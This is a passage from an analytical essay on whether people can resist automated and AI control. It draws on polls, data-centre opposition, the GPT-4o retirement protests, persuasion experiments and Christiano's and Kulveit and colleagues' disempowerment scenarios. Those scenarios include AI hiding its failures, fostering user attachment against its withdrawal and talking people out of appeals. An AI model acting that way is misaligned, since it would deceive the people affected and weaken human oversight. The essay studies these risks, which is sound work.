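In an experiment by Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik, which Gallego and Kurer also review, people became more supportive of protectionism after hearing about workers who had lost their jobs to technology. They wanted trade barriers even though they had been told the real cause. A government can impose a tariff fairly easily, whereas few politicians were offering a policy against software. Some people who seem to misattribute job losses may therefore be choosing the most available remedy.

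Findings also differ on whether workers at risk of losing their jobs to automation want more redistribution. Some European surveys find that they do, while a study in Spain found no link. In one experiment, information about automation increased support for redistribution only when paired with political rhetoric presenting redistribution as the answer. This fits Gamson's account of injustice frames.

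Research that Brookings summarises links the populist vote to workers' fear of losing social status and to their loss of economic standing. On this view, workers can turn against the establishment without being mistaken about what harmed them. Gallego and Kurer stress that technology has benefited more people than it has hurt. They also stress that workers in routine jobs who become unemployed tend to stop voting, so the people automation harms most may be among the least visible in politics.

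Evidence that automation turns some workers against the establishment is stronger than evidence that this happens because they mistake its effects for those of trade. Either way, the harm affected how some workers voted and whether they voted at all, rather than producing a grievance focused on technology.

### What people feared from AI in 2026

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of U.S. adults in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected a reduction over the next ten years.

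People may have begun to blame AI too much for job losses, but Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) is better evidence that AI has become a familiar explanation for losing a job. The poll found that 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. Axios comments that research suggests a smaller share of actual job losses, but the question covered everyone a respondent knew. If each respondent knew about the jobs of 50 other people, and losses were spread at random, a loss rate of only about 0.6% would produce that result.

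Estimates of hostility to AI depend heavily on the question asked. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Gallup found that only 39% thought AI did more harm than good, while 52% chose the middle option, that it did equal amounts of both. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people that March and found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

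People also see more harm to the country than to themselves. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 56% of voters said AI hurt job creation and 21% said it helped, while 30% said it hurt their own lives and 26% said it helped. Many people who worry about AI may therefore not have taken the first of Felstiner and colleagues' steps, which is to recognise a harm to themselves.

When people do assign responsibility, they assign it to both companies and government. Only 27% of adults, and 20% of those under 30, told Gallup they trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. In a poll covered by torre.news' *Americans concerned over AI amid cost-of-living crisis*, more than half said technology companies should be financially responsible for the jobs AI eliminates. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* describes widespread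 scepticism about government policy, though Republicans were divided.

Some of this discontent may become distrust of politics in general. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to see the political system as "rigged". The link was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for its pay. Jacobs cautions that such links don't show which belief came first. Someone who already thinks the system is rigged may expect the worst from AI.

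### How much data centre opposition has stopped

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and other online services, have drawn much more organised opposition than AI software has. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an early count, found 142 activist groups in 24 American states. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of active groups had risen from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the following spring.

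Estimates of what these groups have stopped depend on how "stopped" is defined. Data Center Watch includes delays in its 2025 figures, which Fortune (2026) reported in May, and in its *Q1 2026* (2026). The news site Heatmap counts cancellations. Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) gives Heatmap's yearly totals, which rose from two in 2023 to six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Heatmap's latest estimate is in its *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives more detail. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a separate count by Relae.

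| Source | Period | Outcome counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Random Lengths News | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| McLaren | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
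| Heatmap News | 2026 to early October | Cancelled | Not given | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's figure for the third quarter is twice Relae's. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and a few very large ones can change the total, so the dollar figures are less reliable than the trend. Many of the projects in Data Center Watch's counts may still go ahead.

Heatmap's data suggest that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled. This doesn't show that protest alone defeated them, since a developer short of money or electricity may already have reason to leave when residents object. Relae's figures give clearer evidence of political power. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects in its data, formally rejecting seven and blocking four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

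State politicians also filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both main parties proposed statewide moratoriums. Maine came within one House vote of a ban, and New York and Texas later imposed moratoriums. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes governments adopting restrictions before any developer has proposed a project. McLaren writes that ballot measures on data centres dominated November's midterm elections.

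Opponents don't always win. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. The industry is still growing quickly, and Heatmap reported that the largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The cancelled investments would have been spread over several years, so comparing their total with that single year's spending would exaggerate how much of the growth opponents have stopped.

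### Power, water and noise, or AI

Data Center Watch's early report found that opponents mainly had local concerns, such as higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune, objected that electricity customers, rather than the developer, would pay for new infrastructure. Egan, writing for an industrial trade publication, saw more "not in my backyard" sentiment than hostility to technology.

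Electricity also worries people who have no data centre nearby. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern as AI improves, 24% named blackouts and 21% job losses. Only 12% would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy prices.

National opinion polls also suggest that fear of AI isn't the main cause of the growing opposition to data centres. Heatmap found in August 2026 that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, whereas a year earlier they had been roughly evenly split. Over about the same period, the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 50% to 52%, and it had also been 52% in 2023. Even if all of those people opposed a local data centre, they could not account for the 75%.

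However, a worry that hasn't grown can still lead to protest once people have something specific to oppose. People who had disliked AI for years may have had no way to act on it until a developer applied to build in their county. News of cancellations elsewhere could then have encouraged them, as Scotland's reversal probably encouraged English students.

A survey experiment could help separate these motives. Researchers could describe the same building, with the same noise and use of water and power, to three groups, calling it an AI data centre for one, a data centre for hospital records for another and a factory for the third. With 1,000 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points. If opposition barely changed, people would be objecting to the building. If they were much more hostile to the AI version, they would be objecting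 partly to AI itself.

### Protests against AI companies

Protesters have also targeted the companies that develop AI. The campaign group PauseAI has held small demonstrations outside their offices since 2023. In September 2025 a few people went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, demanding that the companies stop racing to build more powerful systems. These protests show all the markers of a grievance, since the protesters named AI, blamed its developers and demanded a change to what the companies were building. But the protesters were few and, like the campaigners against SyRI, they mostly feared future harm.

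Hollywood's writers had more leverage when they went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Like the gig workers who struck over apps, they made demands of companies that depended on their work. They won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI, whereas a county that rejects a data centre sets no rules for how the technology is used.

### Real targets or substitutes

Data centres show that diffuse concerns about AI can focus on a specific target. A proposed data centre has a name, an owner and a public hearing where opponents can see one another, and it threatens a whole neighbourhood at once, so it meets the conditions for a focal grievance much better than a gradual loss of jobs does. Local officials can also reject it without having to replace it.

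Data centres are mostly a substitute target for people who want to resist automated control. The systems in the four episodes needed very little computing power, so a complete ban on new data centres would not have stopped any of them. A company that loses a site in one county can also build in another, and its software keeps working everywhere. If cancellations became common enough to make computing scarce, they could slow the development of AI that needs more computing power or make it more expensive to use. The cancellation figures can't show whether this has happened.

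People also complain about the software itself. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, respondents of different ages and political views objected to companies adding AI to products without giving them a choice. One had switched search engines and email providers to avoid it. Switching may solve the problem for one person, but nobody else sees the protest, and the company may not know why the customer left.

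Residents can at least object to a data centre in public and get an answer. But a developer could meet most of their objections by paying for its own electricity, recycling its water and building further from homes, without changing the AI that runs inside.

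## Whether capable AI control would be harder to resist

The fear of control by AI concerns software far more capable than anything in the four episodes. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, and Ofqual's model could not read students' work. Capable AI control means steering people's choices and opportunities with AI that can predict, explain, persuade and adapt far better than those systems could. The evidence about it is still mostly indirect, and comes from arguments about where AI is heading and from experiments on narrower abilities.

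### Three arguments about control without a ruler

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government that organises its decisions around algorithms. He thought it could bring benefits, such as catching more tax evaders, but he objected that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand them and take part in them. This gets harder as programmers build algorithms on top of one another. He gave the example of Amazon warehouses where software puts each item wherever there is space, which is efficient but leaves workers unable to find anything without the software. Danaher feared that, even without computers seizing power, people would accept similar systems in government for good reasons and end up constrained by what the writer Evgeny Morozov called "invisible barbed wire".

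In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described what might happen if researchers fail to make AI do what people intend. AI would be best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A police force that used it to reduce complaints might eventually suppress them and hide its failures. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but Christiano expected their pushes for reform to be poorly directed, and thought there might be no single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. This part of the argument doesn't require any AI to seek power, though the essay's other half separately discusses AI systems that do.

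*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its users asked. On this account, institutions serve people partly because they need those people. Governments need workers to tax and soldiers who will obey, and companies need staff and customers. If AI replaced most of this work, strikes would lose their force and governments would have less reason to give way. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. It doesn't claim that today's institutions are just, or that anyone has to plan the change.

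Together, these arguments are stronger than the claim that nobody would notice. People who noticed might still be unable to agree on what to attack, as Christiano feared, and even if they agreed, they might have nothing left to withhold, as Kulveit and colleagues feared. Past protests provide some evidence about how people find a target, but much less about the loss of leverage, because every government and company involved still depended on people.

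*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios like the one in Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička points out that people have organised against technologies in the past, and their governments have changed course. This is a fair criticism of how the scenarios treat protest, although Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would coordinate to stop the process. They argue that a company growing rich from AI could use its money to influence the government and public opinion. Jedlička's historical examples show that opposition is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

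Six features made the earlier systems easier to resist. Their errors were often visibly crude, some systems harmed many people at once, and most were known by a single name. Their owners could switch them off, people could often go back to an older method, and the courts, newspapers and unions that challenged them were not themselves automated. Capable AI could remove each of these features, though some look much harder to remove than others.

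### Errors that no longer look absurd

A woman who earned nothing while on benefits could see that Robodebt's income figure of A$1,000 a fortnight was wrong. Capable AI could check payslips and bank records, make fewer such mistakes and give a reasonable explanation for those it still made.

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested how useful such explanations are. Twenty language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refused requests, including applications for food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States. In one case, a family had too many assets to qualify for public housing and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. A small model's explanation correctly stated that their assets were above the $100,000 limit. If they had brought their assets below the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would still have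 refused them because of the home.

When a refusal had several reasons, an applicant who fixed everything the explanation mentioned would still have been refused in 37% of the cases where the explanation fully stated a correct reason. A family in that position would find it hard to complain, because everything in the model's explanation was true.

However, the problem was smaller in more advanced models. The five most advanced mentioned enough for the applicant to succeed in 92% to 99% of these refusals, while the weakest of the 20 did so in 23%. This is some evidence against the fear that more capable AI will give more misleading explanations. But nobody had told these models to discourage applicants, and all the refusals were correct under the rules, so the results don't show how well a model would defend a wrong decision.

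*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closer to that question. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read explanations written by a language model recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, more than people who had expert explanations or no explanation. On balance, the explanations therefore helped people catch the AI's errors, but they still failed to recover from over half of them.

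Resistance may also depend less on crude errors than it seems to. In tests, Ofqual's model was rarely wrong by more than one grade, but students could compare its results with their teachers' grades. People with an independent second opinion can object to plausible errors as well as absurd ones.

### Harm that arrives one person at a time

England's exam boards released results on a single day by custom, but an AI system that decides each case as soon as the information arrives doesn't need a results day. In the cases compared earlier, people found a common target fastest when everyone was harmed at once, so an organisation that wanted to avoid protest would have good reason to spread the harm out over time.

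A change to a widely used AI model can still affect all its users at once. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions and protests within hours, and that OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

Lai analysed 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. Of the 31 posts that called the change "forced" or used similar terms, 52% mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of the rest. The sample is small, but the pattern fits what psychologists call reactance, the tendency to resist when someone takes away a choice.

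These users had mostly talked to the model alone, just as people open their letters alone, but they found a common cause faster than the English students did. The comparison is imperfect because these users had lost a product they liked and OpenAI had announced the change, whereas a benefits agency could change its software without telling anyone.

### No single system to name

Danaher's point about algorithms built on top of other algorithms applies here. A bank's decision to reject a loan application might depend on one company's identity check, another's estimate of the applicant's income and the bank's own model. Each company might replace its AI every few months, so the system could be gone before people had agreed on a name for it.

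People can often name a broader target. Students with disappointing International Baccalaureate results named the organisation, and many gig workers have protested against several companies at once. But a broader target makes it harder to agree on a demand. "Stop using AI" is easy to chant, but it doesn't specify which of the bank's three systems should change. Christiano's prediction of poorly directed anger seems most convincing here.

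The GPT-4o protests provide evidence for both sides. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, so one model's name held a campaign together for months. Unlike the people who shouted "fuck the algorithm", these campaigners wanted to save a system. But in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service might switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

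Users could no longer be sure which model was answering them, and the switching became part of their complaint. People who had talked to GPT-4o for a year had enough experience to notice a change in its manner, while someone whose only contact with a system is a refusal letter has nothing to compare it with.

### Owners who can still switch it off

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined humans delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He thought humans would eventually be unable to reverse this, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world, including the AI systems, would not want it reversed.

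Users might also defend a system. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, mentions a researcher's warning that a model designed to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The model doesn't have to plan this, since users may not want to lose something that comforts them.

OpenAI did eventually switch GPT-4o off. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000 people for every hundred million users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were revolting again, but this time OpenAI went ahead, 190 days after it had first removed the model. OpenAI said it had used what it learned from the complaints to improve the personality of later models, which may have weakened the opposition.

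The protests therefore delayed the owner by about six months. But OpenAI had a newer model to offer and probably lost little by retiring the old one. A government that wanted to switch off the AI behind its welfare payments would be in a much worse position, because people who needed the money would have reason to object even if they hated the system. Kulveit and colleagues add that a country or company that gave up useful AI might fall behind its rivals. Owners may therefore keep the power to switch a system off long after the consequences of doing so have become unacceptable.

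### No old method to go back to

England could drop its model within days because teachers had already submitted grades. Kulveit and colleagues expect such alternatives to decline. If employers and students believe AI will soon do a job, they have less reason to teach or learn it, and the skill may become scarce before the AI is ready. Amazon's warehouses are at a later stage, since workers who rejected the software would have no older layout to return to.

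The alternative doesn't have to be as good as the system it replaces. Ofqual thought teachers' grades were too generous, but the government used them anyway. An agency can stop using a system to demand money or select people for investigation without replacing it. When the Australian government gave up collecting debts based on averages, nobody lost a payment they needed. The ability to drop a system is therefore likely to last longer where AI is used to accuse or punish people than where they rely on it for money, medicine or electricity.

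Another AI system could also serve as the fallback, as GPT-4o did when users rejected its replacement, but only if someone keeps the old system available. Wu notes that in February 2026 OpenAI also withdrew the latest version of GPT-4o from the service it sells to software developers. By August it had not offered a permanent copy of that version, and the newest permanent copy available was from November 2024.

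### Courts, reporters and unions that use AI

Legal aid lawyers helped to end Robodebt, a trade magazine exposed Horizon, and the United Auto Workers backed a lawsuit over MiDAS. All three relied on people to read documents and decide whom to believe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI might come to interpret laws and even decide court cases, leaving the law too complicated for people to use without AI's help. They also think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect.

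Unions could lose power even if they remained entirely human, because AI that could do most jobs would make many strikers as easy to replace as couriers are now. But the English students and the postmasters won mainly through public embarrassment, politicians and the courts, rather than by withholding their labour. Those methods would remain useful as long as officials had to care about votes and obey judges.

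A court or newspaper can use AI without siding with the organisation it is investigating. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers an AI system that would explain an agency's decisions to the people affected. The agency could use it to produce justifications that discourage appeals, but it could also tell people who can't afford a lawyer what evidence they need and when the deadline is. Human officials can also write misleading reasons, and courts struggle to find out what those officials were really thinking.

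Arunkumar V's results suggest that automated checking can work if people ask the right question. When AI judges were asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, they approved nearly all the explanations, including those that would have led the applicant to another refusal. A strong AI judge could spot these failures when asked whether following the explanation would work. A newspaper could use the second question to expose an agency that used only the first. The greater danger is that the agency, the court and the newspaper might all rely on models that miss the same errors, or that only the agency could afford a good model.

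### How far AI can talk people round

Robodebt's managers left a telephone number off their letters because conversations with staff cost money. An agency with capable AI could afford to talk to everyone who complained, for as long as each person liked, and might persuade many of them to give up.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation. AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. It also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds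 to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people who talked to one of 19 models. Giving a model personal information about its listener, or training it on such information, added only about 0.4 points to its persuasive effect. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added about 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, so an opponent could look for errors in what they said.

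*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which telling them that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by about 6.8 points. A label saying that they were talking to AI made no difference. The 6.8-point reduction is large, given that the leading models in the 2025 experiments typically moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points. A campaign that convinced people that an agency's chatbot was there to talk them out of appealing might therefore make the chatbot much less persuasive.

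AI can also encourage people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a short conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Most of this increase came from people who already sympathised with the cause. Protest organisers often need to reach people like these, who agree with them but have not yet acted.

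In the petition studies, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to sign. This is a reason to be careful with the other results, because an AI that can change what someone thinks about a policy can't necessarily stop them from protesting. None of these experiments tested whether AI could talk people out of a complaint about something that had happened to them. The participants were also paid to take part, and signing a petition takes little effort.

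The agency would still have a clear advantage in reaching people. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle to using AI for political persuasion may be getting people to talk to it at all. A campaign has to find its audience, whereas an agency can link to its chatbot in the letter refusing someone's claim.

### England's grades with a better system

Suppose capable AI had been available when the government cancelled England's 2020 exams. The AI reads each student's coursework, practice exams and homework, then writes a personal letter explaining each grade. Ministers still want the overall results to match those of 2019. The exam boards send out the letters in random order over ten weeks, so there is no results day.

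Fewer people would have reason to protest, because the system would be fairer in some ways. A strong student at a school with no history of top grades, who could get at most an A under Ofqual's formula, might get an A* for her own work. Private schools would no longer gain from having small classes.

Better AI could choose more sensibly which students to refuse an A*, but the limit on top grades would remain. To keep A*s at 7.7% of the 718,276 entries, instead of the 13.9% that teachers proposed, the exam boards would still have to refuse at least 44,500 of the proposed A*s, or about 45% of them.

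Each of these students would get a specific and probably accurate letter, which might mention a weak conclusion in a history essay. But many would have received an A* if ministers had allowed more of them. Like the family with two obstacles to public housing, they would be told something true but not everything that stood in their way. Two friends who compared letters would find different reasons for the same disappointment, and might become suspicious even if each had found their own letter persuasive.

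Sending the letters out slowly would achieve less than the earlier example with a hundred people suggests. About 25,000 grades in 2020 were at least two steps below the teachers' assessments. If the same number fell that far here, about 2,500 would arrive each week. If only 2% of those led someone to protest, around 50 people would protest each week, enough to start a campaign and keep it going until more letters arrived. The delay would also create a new grievance, because universities offer a limited number of places each autumn and students whose letters came last would find those places taken.

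Students could therefore still object to the gap between their teachers' grades and the official ones, to the ministers' limit and to the places they had lost while waiting. Danaher's objection would also still apply, since a letter about one essay doesn't let anyone examine how the whole system works. The protest would probably be slower and smaller than the real one, and aimed more at ministers than at the algorithm, because blaming an algorithm is less convincing when it has sent each student two pages of thoughtful comments.

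This outcome depends heavily on arrangements outside the AI. If teachers had stopped predicting grades because AI marked all schoolwork, and universities admitted students throughout the year, the same AI would be much harder to resist. A student would have no second opinion to compare with the letter and no shared deadline with other students.

### Why capable AI might be easier to resist

Separate scoring systems resemble the many crossroads on Schelling's map, but a widely shared AI model could be more like the lone house. If hundreds of organisations relied on the same few AI models, one fault could wrong all their customers in the same way in the same week. The customers would then have one target, if they could find out which model each organisation used. Without a public register or a leak, they might still blame hundreds of separate organisations.

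AI could also do much of the work that volunteers did in the #NotMyDebt campaign. It could read thousands of letters, find the wording they share and recalculate each debt in an afternoon. This would have helped the postmasters less in Horizon's early years, because only the Post Office could see all the complaints. Even with excellent tools, victims need access to the records, so laws that require organisations to disclose them may matter more than the tools.

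Better decisions would leave people with less to protest about. Danaher discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and that some privileged people may dislike automation for this reason. Danaher doesn't endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same prejudices into software. But he accepts that resisting automated systems has a moral downside if they are fairer or more accurate than the officials they replace.

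People may also resist AI before it becomes hard to resist. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict before such AI exists, and the campaigns against data centres suggest that people are willing to act early. Such a conflict could produce laws that keep human appeals and older methods in place while governments still depend on workers and voters. This is a good reply to the claim that opposition must come too late, although early opposition could also target the wrong things.

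### Telling acceptance from silence

Counting demonstrations would not reveal why people were not protesting against capable AI. The AI could have treated them well or harmed them without their noticing, or they could have noticed the harm but seen no point in complaining.

People sometimes have good reason to accept a decision that goes against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people in which an AI interviewer collected personal experiences of political issues, and a display showed these next to the predicted support for each policy. All the participants then saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate and felt they understood other people better.

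If the display was accurate, participants learned something true about why others disagreed, which is a sound reason to accept losing. But a government could show equally moving stories to win support for a decision it had made for corrupt reasons. The experiment measured only whether people thought the decisions were legitimate.

Researchers could test whether acceptance depends on ignorance by taking 5,000 people whom an AI system had refused a benefit and sending a random half of them everything relevant to their case, including the factors that decided it, the results of similar applicants and the system's known error rate. If 5% of the others appealed, the study would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 7% in the informed group. A rise would suggest that some people had kept quiet because they did not know enough. Independent reviewers would also need to re-decide a sample of cases,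 because people can appeal against a correct decision or accept a wrong one. Felstiner and colleagues worried that a researcher's questions might make people notice a harm, but this study would set out to do that.

Such a test could find wrong decisions, but it would miss the kind of loss that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues. They describe a society in which people grow richer, public services improve and each decision is reasonable, but people steadily lose influence over society as a whole. There might be no refusal for anyone to appeal against. To detect this loss, they propose tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision.
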